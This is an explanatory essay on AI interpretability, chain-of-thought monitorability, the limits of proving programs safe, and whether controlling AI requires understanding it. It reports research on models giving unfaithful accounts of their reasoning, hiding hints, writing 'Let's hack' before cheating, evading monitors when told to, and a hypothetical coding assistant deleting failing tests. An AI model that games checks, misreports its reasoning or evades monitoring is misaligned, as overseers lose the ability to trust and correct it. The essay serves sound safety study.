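Nanda accepts that much of Cammarata's work is interesting, but IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as calling it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with one meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

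His larger objection is that understanding many parts of a model doesn't guarantee a complete understanding of it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a neuron for socks, could be part of a plan to take over the world. Nobody could guess the plan from the description of either neuron. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a behaviour may depend on far more than two neurons at once. Most pairs never interact in any important way, and researchers can rule out many of them using the connection strengths, but they would still have to explain the combinations that matter.

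The number of unexplained poles is also large. A model with a million neurons has two million poles. If people do not understand 2% to 4% of them, that leaves 40,000 to 80,000, and dangerous behaviour may depend on some of those.

Cammarata argues that the work gets easier as it proceeds. In a passage quoted by thezvi, he compares it to solving a crossword, because each explanation limits what the neighbouring parts can mean. He says larger models also help, because their neurons are more specialised and so easier to recognise. He therefore thinks that mapping a whole network may be easier than looking for one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts that nobody would know to look for. AI agents would do most of the mapping, since people could never examine so many neurons themselves. His strongest conclusion is that this mapping might be most of what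 interpretability needs, though he calls that "highly speculative".

The crossword comparison would hold if wrong explanations tended to clash with their neighbours, but they may not. An agent that has mislabelled one neuron could interpret the next to fit the mistake, and the map would look coherent but be wrong. A better test is whether the map lets people predict behaviour they have not yet seen. The results of November 2026 show successful prediction of the firing of single neurons, but not of the behaviour of a whole model.

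It is also uncertain how far the findings extend to the most advanced systems. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including the open model Kimi K3. But *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques work on companies' private models, whose architectures are secret. The companies could run the tests themselves.

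### Amodei's aim for 2027

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wanted something like a medical scan for models that could reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that users could exploit.

By the end of November 2026, the published evidence did not show that anyone had reached that point. The nearest test of practical use is in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Neurons usually detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Changing neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in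 models. They helped show, too, that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed only to hide it.

These abilities are useful, but we can't tell whether they find "most model problems" because the total number of problems is unknown. If auditors find eight of ten planted problems, they know their success rate only for problems that researchers thought to plant. The rate could be much lower for problems that arise on their own, particularly behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Finding problems "reliably" also requires a known rate of false alarms, which the usual comparison with random text does not provide.

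Amodei did not say whether "by 2027" meant the beginning or the end of the year. If he meant the end, Anthropic has thirteen months from the November papers to meet its target, and automated study of neurons could advance quickly in that time. But the AI Futures Project expects automated researchers in the same year if companies do not slow down. If that forecast is right and Anthropic meets its target, people will become able to detect most problems in a model at about the time they start letting models design their successors.

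## Whether a system's own account of its reasoning can be trusted

Researchers can also ask a model how it reached an answer, or read its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering. This seemed to avoid the difficulty of interpreting a network's internal activity, which can take hours for a single answer. An engineer who wanted to know why the coding assistant had deleted a failing test could read its reasoning.

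Reasoning models made it more promising to monitor a model by reading its reasoning. Their reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer and ignores the text that led to it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reasoning may therefore contain things that training has taught a model to keep out of its answers. Models that cheated on tasks have often first written something like "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

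A chain of thought is readable if people can follow it, faithful if the causes it gives for the answer are the real ones, and complete if it leaves out nothing that mattered. Suppose an AI assistant deleted a test because a deadline was near and because its instructions did not forbid it. If it wrote only "The deadline is near, so I'll delete this test", its text would be readable and faithful but incomplete. If it wrote instead that it deleted the test because the test was out of date, when that had played no part in the decision, its text would be readable but neither faithful nor complete.

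Either text would still let a supervisor stop the deletion. Many safety researchers therefore care less about faithfulness than about monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from the available evidence whether a model is doing something harmful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring two parts of it, legibility (roughly, readability) and coverage (roughly, completeness).

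### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers used circuit tracing to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing any working. As Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains, the model follows two paths at once. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit. Suppose the first path narrows the sum of 36 and 59 to between 88 and 97. The second uses only the final digits:

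6 + 9 = 15, so the sum ends in 5

The only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be rough, as long as its range covers no more than ten numbers.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. That method is correct, but the tracing had shown Claude using a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text by people, who carry the 1, but had to develop its own internal method of doing it. Nothing in its training required the explanation to match the method. The false explanation was not necessarily a lie, since the model may have no access to how it adds.

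Claude gave this explanation after the answer, so it could not have influenced the answer. A chain of thought comes first and can be the working itself. Anthropic found examples of both real and invented working. On a problem that involved the square root of 0.64, the steps that Claude wrote matched its internal activity. On one that involved the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate, it claimed to have used a calculator that it did not have. In another version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4, and the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. Claude worked backwards,

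4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the reasoning arrived at that one instead.

### Whether models can report their internal states

A model's account of itself would be more useful if it depended on what was happening inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether it does by planting a known state in a model and asking about it. He recorded the model's activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a comparison text. He then told the model he might inject a thought, and added the difference between the two recordings to its activity. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought related to loudness or shouting, before its own output could have given it a clue.

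Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named a concept injected into their internal activity about 20% of the time when Lindsey chose the best layer and strength for the injection. He calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that the models may have made up other details in their reports. In another experiment, he put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it did not belong. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it said it had intended the word. Its report did depend on its internal state, even though Lindsey had planted the intention it claimed.

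In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models a stricter test. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". A model that picked a position at random would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
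|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These averages cover six ways of labelling the positions, and accuracy depended heavily on the labels. With the digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time. Zou and colleagues also used only the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the rates for ordinary concepts would probably be lower. However, the models could not locate random changes of the same size, which suggests that they were responding to more than the size of the change.

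Critics of this research argue that the models may only be detecting that something is abnormal. Zou and colleagues reply that such detection can still count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and is more than a direct translation of it into words. In an experiment reported in *Latent Introspection* (2026), the researchers removed the injection before asking about it, so the conversation contained no clue. The models' answers still carried information about the concept, so the injected state had evidently persisted, but the experiment could not show whether the models also represented that state as their own.

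Naming a planted concept is also much easier than explaining a decision. A model that can sometimes detect the planted concept "bread" in its own activity might still be unable to explain accurately how it adds numbers or why it deleted a test.

### The planted-hint test

To check whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers need to know at least one real cause of the answer. Anthropic's researchers arranged this in 2025 by planting hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated their test on 12 open models in four steps:

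1. He asked a multiple-choice question and recorded the model's answer.
2. He asked it again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it.
3. He kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. He had another model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in Anthropic's test acknowledged the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where its answer switched. The average for DeepSeek R1 was 39%.

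In Young's test, the rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. DeepSeek R1 scored 75%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's test. Young suggests several possible reasons, including more explicit hints, changes to the model, and a broader standard for acknowledgement. The rates also depended on the judge. Of the same 10,276 switched answers, 70% counted as acknowledging the hint under his main judge and 83% under a second method. For one Qwen model, the two figures were 68% and 99%. The test is therefore better for ranking models under one set of rules than for measuring how faithful any of them is.

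The models mentioned some kinds of hint much more often than others. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79% of cases, the professor's opinion in 54%, and a claim that they had chosen the option themselves in an earlier conversation in only 36%. Part of this last result may be chance. Only 650 of 5,976 answers changed when that hint was added, and Young asked each question just once without a hint, so some of those answers might have changed anyway, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

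Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes another objection, from Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava. They showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For example, a model might look for arguments in favour of the professor's option and choose it because of the arguments it finds. Its text would give real causes of the answer but omit the hint that prompted the search, so it would be incomplete rather than unfaithful. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

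*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training. But people who see only the final answer miss most of these mentions. By Young's rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases and the final answer in about 29%.

### Why long tasks may have to pass through text

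Monitoring a model's written reasoning is hard on multiple-choice questions because the model can often answer them without writing any. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, distinguish a model's tendency to reason in text from its need to. A model might lose the tendency, but the usual design of language models requires it to reason in text on long enough tasks.

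In that design, information moves only upwards through the layers while the model produces a word or fragment. To return a result to the lower layers for more work, the model has to write it down and read it back in. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer can do one step of reasoning, and a problem takes 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before. The model needs

1,000 ÷ 100 = 10

passes through its layers, so it has to write at least nine fragments along the way. If the most dangerous acts, such as a long campaign of sabotage, take this much planning, some of the plan must appear in the text.

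The argument does not guarantee that a reader could follow the model's plan. Nine fragments could be far too few, and the model might use them in a way that people cannot decode. Korbak and colleagues think models write understandable reasoning mainly because they first learned from human text. They also accept that the visible reasoning might look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the network's activity, and that some dangerous acts need little reasoning.

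"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" warns that ordinary decisions by developers could end the opportunity to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Heavy reinforcement learning might pull the text away from normal language. If developers reward reasoning for looking acceptable, it may become a worse guide to what the model does. A new architecture might let models reason at length without writing. The paper therefore asks companies to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them before training or releasing a model. It does not ask them to preserve monitorability in every case, since training the reasoning directly might also make models safer.

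### Monitorability in late 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported the reassuring finding that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was better at controlling its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack quotes the accompanying model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

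OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Astra may have behaved better, but if the monitor relied partly on the reasoning text, some of the drop could come from that text revealing less.

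The reported change in Astra's architecture worried some researchers more than the model itself. Fortune (2026) describes it as a "looped" design, in which the model runs through the same layers several times before writing the next fragment. With four loops, the 100-layer model above could do 400 steps per fragment and would need only two fragments instead of nine. The researchers feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, though they did not necessarily blame the loops for Astra's lower monitorability. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Gizmodo notes that Pachocki had co-signed the 2025 paper.

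Monitors can also do worse when they read a system's reasoning. Exame reports that in a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a newer OpenAI model checked records in which Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only Astra's actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. The monitor may have accepted a plausible justification, but OpenAI has not explained the result or said how many records the comparison covered. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

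OpenAI expects the decline to continue. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that better pre-training and some changes in architecture help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they do write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their written reasoning were not always better at evading monitors. Inc. Russia adds that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power.

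Training may also reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. If half of a model's answers are unsafe, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether the next answer is unsafe. If the reasoning makes the reader 90% sure, 0.47 bits remain, so the text has supplied 0.53. This training improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and it helped monitors predict unsafe answers from other models. But the reward doesn't require the reasoning to give the real causes of the output. A model could still score well if its chain of thought disclosed that it would delete a test but gave a false reason for doing so.

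## What cannot be proved in advance about a program

If people can't fully read a system's internal activity or rely on its account of itself, they might still hope to prove that it is safe before they run it. Engineers already prove that some programs, such as those that schedule trains, will behave as intended. Several writers argue that nobody could do this for a superintelligent AI, citing old theorems about what programs can determine about other programs. The theorems are correct, but they rule out less than these writers suggest.

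### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. The halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, is to decide for any program and any input whether the program will halt. No program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose someone had a perfect checker. A programmer could then write a program that gives its own code to the checker and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers "halts", the program loops forever, and if it answers "never halts", the program stops at once. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

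In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what programs do, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a failing test. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which a checker can easily detect.

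The proof shows that a perfect checker for the forbidden act would also solve the halting problem. Take any program M, seal it off so that it cannot touch any files, and write a second program with two steps:

1. Run M.
2. Delete the failing test.

The second program deletes the test if M finishes, but never reaches step 2 if M runs forever. A checker that could always determine whether the second program deletes the test could therefore determine whether M halts, for any M.

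M could be a very short program that tries the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists, and computers have found none up to 4 × 10¹⁸. The checker would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether the second program is safe.

### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

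In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this proof to an AI far more intelligent than any person. They imagine a control program that runs the AI if and only if doing so will not harm people. The control program must decide whether a given program will cause harm with a given input. They put a routine that harms people in place of the deleted test, and the same two steps show that no checker can always decide correctly.

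This result concerns programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that it has some way to harm people. A checker for the machine would then have to check every program it might run. They add that Rice's theorem also rules out a general test for whether a machine is superintelligent.

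The Max Planck Society, where two of the researchers worked, announced the result under the title *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. Yuan (2021) reports that Alfonseca said AGI might be a century or more away, and that if it never came, "our theorem will become just a theoretical exercise". Most forecasts published in 2026 put strong AI much sooner.

### Proofs about a chosen program

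Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied that builders need a proof about only one program, and the theorem does not rule that out. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the case to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Guerzhoy made a similar objection to the claim that no machine could learn human-like behaviour, since how hard a problem is in general is weak evidence of how hard a particular case is.

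One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples now supports this reply. A "busy beaver" is the program that writes the most symbols before halting, among all programs of a given size for a very simple computer. No general method can identify busy beavers, and about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. People thus answered a hard question about particular programs, although the general problem remains unsolvable and the six-state case may be out of reach.

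CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligent machine must run arbitrary programs. As Turing noted, people can follow any program with pencil and paper, but they have reasons for what they choose to work on. A builder could likewise design an AI that runs only certain kinds of routine. This argument is weaker for today's coding agents, which routinely write and run new programs, sometimes for strangers. Their operators can still limit which files those programs can reach and how long they run.

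A checker can also be useful without being right about every program. Alfonseca and colleagues require their control program to allow everything harmless, and they concede that an approximate checker could have an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". But approving a harmful program is worse than blocking a harmless one, so a checker could approve only programs it can prove safe and block the rest, including any it hasn't cleared within an hour. It would block some harmless programs but never approve a harmful one, and Rice's theorem does not rule this out. Some programming languages already use such a check to rule out certain kinds of error. The practical difficulty is building a checker that does not block nearly everything useful.

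### Finite computers and changing systems

The halting problem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with finite memory must eventually either stop or return exactly to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. In principle, a much larger computer could therefore determine whether it stops. In most neural networks, each pass through the layers takes a fixed number of steps, so it always finishes. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that one could check such a network by trying all 2ᴸ inputs of *L* binary digits.

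This is rarely practical. A computer that made 10¹⁸ checks a second would need

2⁸⁰ ÷ 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.2 million seconds, or 14 days

for inputs of 80 digits, which is ten characters of ordinary text. For inputs of 300 digits, fewer than 40 characters, it would need more than 10⁶⁴ years.

Cleverer methods avoid trying every input, but they have limits too. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites proofs that verifying even simple properties of common neural networks is "NP-complete", which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. For one simplified kind of transformer, the design behind language models, the memory required for verification can grow exponentially. These results are about the worst case, as Großmann says, and a particular network might be much easier to verify.

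Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people could verify one fixed system of finite size, but argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it modifies itself. He also argues that having a second AI supervise the first would not help, because any adequate supervisor would be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own.

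Builders could forbid each change to an AI until somebody has proved the new version safe. They would have to give up any change they could not verify, and a company whose AI was designing its own successors might fall months behind a rival that skipped the proofs. But the supervisor can be less capable than the system it checks. If an AI has to supply a proof with each change, a short, well-understood program can check the proof line by line, even if no person could have found it.

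### Guaranteed safe AI

Melo and colleagues conclude that builders should construct systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify a finished system of unknown design. For example, a language model running in a loop as an agent might never stop, but a counter can end the loop after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest a filter that checks each output and replaces any forbidden one with a harmless default. For the coding assistant, the filter could block every command that alters a test file, which would make the assistant safe in this one respect regardless of how it works inside.

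Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, develop this idea into a general programme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. They want developers of systems above some level of risk to have to show that those systems are safe, as the builders of critical infrastructure do. They think systems with such guarantees could remain competitive with those that lack them.

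The programme seems feasible for the coding assistant's test files. A computer's file system follows written rules, so engineers could model it accurately, and "no test file changes" is an exact specification. A rule against sending confidential information to strangers is much harder to formalise, because the model would have to capture who counts as a stranger and what a stranger could infer from an innocent-looking message. "Do not harm people" would require modelling people, economies and diseases.

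A guarantee is only as good as the model behind it. Suppose the proof limits the risk of disaster to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The most that anyone can then promise is a risk below

0.000001 + 0.01 ≈ 1%

and nearly all of that comes from the part that the proof does not cover. Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company to improve how a protein binds to its target. The work looks harmless, but a pathogen that uses a closely related binding may exist unnoticed or emerge later, and the same knowledge could then help to make a weapon. No model built today could include a fact that nobody knows yet.

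Großmann doubts that anyone could write the specification either. People disagree about what counts as harm, their views change, and AI systems may change those views. Melo and colleagues likewise say the main practical difficulty with their filter is defining the rule that judges outputs. This objection applies most strongly to a single rule meant to cover all harm. Builders could still prove many narrow properties, such as that a system cannot reach the internet or alter its own log, and each proof would rule out some ways for the system to escape control.

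### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes broader claims. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that some decisions of a superintelligent system will have no explanation that is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. His main argument has three premises:

1. A large network's decision depends on a vast number of factors.
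2. An explanation that includes them all is just a copy of the network, which nobody can take in.
3. An explanation that leaves some out is not completely accurate.

The second premise assumes that no shorter description is equally accurate. Yampolskiy supports it with a fact about data compression. Eight strings have three binary digits, but only 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 strings are shorter, even counting the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight and still tell them apart. The same argument works for any length, so some strings of every length are incompressible. But most of those look random, while a trained network has learned regularities that could allow a shorter description. For example, a short formula describes nearly everything that the network for adding on a 113-hour clock does, but the formula is not completely accurate, so it does not refute Yampolskiy's claim.

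In support of incomprehensibility, he argues plausibly that people have limited memory and intelligence, so some accurate explanations will be too long or too difficult for anyone to understand. He also appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given formal system. He reasons that if an explanation is a proof that a decision was correct, some decisions have no explanation. But a proof that a decision was correct doesn't explain what caused it. An engineer can record every calculation that led a chess program to sacrifice its queen, even if the program had no proof that the move wins.

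Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) adds that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a more intelligent system, even if they know its goals. If they could, they could make the same decisions themselves, and the system would not be more intelligent than they are. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, though he concedes that they could still make statistical predictions better than chance. The earlier claims support that conclusion only if control requires complete explanations and exact predictions. This may be true of perfect control, but operators can stop a system, or undo what it has done, without knowing exactly why it acted.

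### Incomplete explanations can be useful

Even if no complete explanation fits in a human mind, an incomplete one may be all that a person needs. Yampolskiy describes a lender whose network considers a hundred facts about each applicant but explains its decision using only the two most important. He objects that the other 98 also contributed, and that the decision could have been different without them. Whether that matters depends on how much they could contribute. Suppose the lender rejects any score below zero, missed payments count for −5, existing debt counts for −3, and the other 98 facts together can add at most 2. The applicant's score is then at most

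−5 − 3 + 2 = −6

so the two facts fully determine the rejection. They also tell her what to change. If the other facts could add 10, the short explanation would be misleading.

Yampolskiy also gives the example of a five-year-old who asks where babies come from and may hear that a seed and an egg join inside the mother, or that a stork brings them. He uses these answers to show how people oversimplify when their listener cannot follow the full explanation. But only the first answer would let the child correctly predict that a baby grows inside its mother. An incomplete explanation can therefore be true and support correct predictions.

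For safety, the danger is again that the omitted part contains the rare behaviour that matters. Yampolskiy also warns that an advanced AI could tailor believable lies to its listeners. People therefore need to establish some limit on the omitted part's effect, as in the loan example, without relying on what the system tells them.

### Unpredictable moves and a predictable result

People can sometimes predict what a more capable system will achieve without predicting how. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster. A weak player who tries to guess each man's next move can only look for the best move he can see, so he would make the same guess for both. He can still predict that Kasparov will probably win. Chess ratings put a number on this. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score,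 with a draw counting as half a win, of

1 ÷ (1 + 10⁻¹) ≈ 91%

A comment in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, objects that coins behave in the same way, since nobody can predict one toss but everyone expects about half of many tosses to be heads. However, if someone turns ten of the coins over, later tosses do not compensate, whereas if someone moves one of Kasparov's pieces to a worse square, he changes his plan and may well win anyway. We can predict that he will win because he can steer towards a known goal from many different positions.

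A builder can predict that an AI will probably succeed, without predicting how, if its goal is known and it has a good record of reaching it. Chess programs can meet both conditions. The rules define a win, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) observes that a chess program does nothing but play chess, however surprising its moves. A general system isn't limited to one task. If its builders don't know its goal, they can predict only that it will probably reach it. If they oppose that goal, they can expect to lose, as Kasparov's opponent can.

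Even a correct prediction of the result leaves out the damage done in reaching it. Kasparov's admirers do not care how many pieces he gives up, but the coding assistant's owners care a great deal about what it destroys. They could predict with confidence that every remaining test will pass, and be right even if the assistant had deleted the ones that failed. To prevent that, they have to restrict what the assistant may do as well as predict the outcome. A chess arbiter can restrict moves without foreseeing any of them, because the rules of chess define exactly which moves are legal.

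## Whether control requires understanding

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, May 1960), Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people could lose control of machines if they did not understand them in time. He accepted that people might eventually be able to explain anything a machine did. But machines work much faster than their makers, so the explanation could come long after the damage.

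Wiener did not think an off switch would solve this, because the operators of a fast machine could be able to stop it but not know that they should. Patients with locomotor ataxia have a similar problem. Their muscles may be healthy, but they cannot stand up because their brains receive no signals about the position of their limbs. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is ruined by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

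Wiener also pointed to programs that learned to play checkers well enough to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written such a program, and American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* notes that it began beating him quite early. Samuel replied in *Science* that September that "a machine is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Newspapers took up the dispute, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in draft comments two decades later, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed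 an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation.

Samuel's denial that machines have a will does not answer Wiener, because the bottle factory has no will either and does exactly what its owner told it to do. Wiener feared that people would give a machine a purpose slightly different from the one they wanted and find out too late. Samuel's view of where a machine's behaviour comes from was better supported, at least for his own program. He had chosen which features of the board it considered, and learning only adjusted how much each one counted, whereas the makers of a language model choose far less.

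### The argument from opacity

A modern version of Wiener's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To control a system, people need good grounds for confidence about what it will do in new situations.
2. If they do not understand how it works, only tests can provide those grounds.
3. Tests do not cover the situations that matter most.
4. People will not understand how a strong AI works.
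5. Therefore, people cannot control a strong AI with confidence.

If the argument is right, people would have no good reason to expect to keep control of strong AI, though they might still keep it. Similarly, a driver who has never checked her brakes may stop at every red light, but she has no good reason to expect to. One premise is that strong AI will be opaque, and whether that is true depends on how quickly interpretability advances. The other three premises can be checked now, because people already control many things they do not fully understand.

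### Horses, anaesthetics, employees and steam engines

Riders can rely on long experience with horses, which change little between generations. A horse is stronger than its rider, but it cannot plan an escape over several months, and a fence will usually hold it.

Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, though researchers still do not fully agree on how these drugs cause unconsciousness. The same drug has much the same effect on most patients, the doctor can watch their breathing, and the effect wears off when she stops giving it. Doctors learned to use anaesthetics safely partly from deaths, such as that of Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old who died under chloroform in 1848 during an operation on her toenail. They could learn from such failures because each one killed only one patient.

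An employer cannot read an employee's brain, but he knows a great deal about what people want and fear. He can also limit what each employee may do, and dismiss or sue those who abuse his trust. These safeguards fail when one person has too much authority. At Barings Bank, Nick Leeson both traded and ran the office that recorded his trades, so he could hide his losses, which reached £827 million by 1995 and destroyed the bank.

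Newcomen's steam engine worked at close to atmospheric pressure, which limited the harm it could do. Later engines were smaller and more powerful because they used high-pressure steam. In 1803 one of Richard Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich and killed four people. He responded by fitting a second safety valve and a lead plug that would melt if the boiler ran dry. He did this without a theory of heat, but he could see what had burst and knew what each part was for.

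| What people control | What they rely on | Whether a strong AI would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | Long experience of a stable species; inability to plan against its owner; fences | New versions every few months; able to plan; its operators can build barriers |
| Anaesthetic | Similar effects in most patients; one narrow use; quick reversal | Effects vary with the task; many uses; operators can stop it but not undo everything it did |
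| Employee | Shared human nature; limited authority; dismissal and the law | A different kind of mind, though trained on human writing; authority is up to its owners; punishment may not deter it |
| Early steam engine | Low pressure; parts with known jobs; repairs after accidents | Power is up to its owners; only some parts have known jobs; repairs are possible if the accident is small |

These cases count against the claim that people need to predict what a system will do in order to control it. The owner of a horse in a well-fenced field doesn't know where it will walk next, but he only needs to know that it can't jump the fence. People can therefore control a system without knowing what it will do, if they have good reason to be confident about the limits of what it could do. They also don't need to predict its behavior if they will notice any mistake in time to reverse it.

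The cases also show that safeguards, like tests, are an alternative to understanding. A fence, a spending limit and a safety valve all make failures less harmful without making them easier to foresee. Strong AI could have similar safeguards, but they would make it less useful. For example, an AI that may only suggest changes to a program is easier to control than one that can install them, but it saves its owners less work.

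Long experience is harder to rely on with AI. A popular model may handle more requests in a month than a drug has patients in a century, so its makers would soon know a lot about its ordinary behaviour. But the next version may behave differently, and a model's good behaviour with little power is weak evidence of how it would behave with more. Similarly, ten years of honestly handling £100 a day is weak evidence that a clerk could be trusted with £100 million.

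### What ten thousand clean tests show

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all 10,000 is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. If the true failure rate were higher than 3 in 10,000, a perfect record would therefore be less than 5% likely, and testers can rule out such rates with 95% confidence. They cannot rule out 3 in 10,000 itself. In a billion uses, that rate would produce

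0.0003 × 1,000,000,000 = 300,000 failures

The true failure rate could be zero, since the calculation gives only an upper limit. That limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n* after *n* tests without a failure, so testers would need about three billion such tests to bring it down to one failure in a billion uses.

Aircraft engineers have long faced this problem. A flight-critical component of a commercial aircraft should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need three billion flights without a failure, or 30 billion hours. That would take about 3.4 million years with one copy of the component, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies running together.

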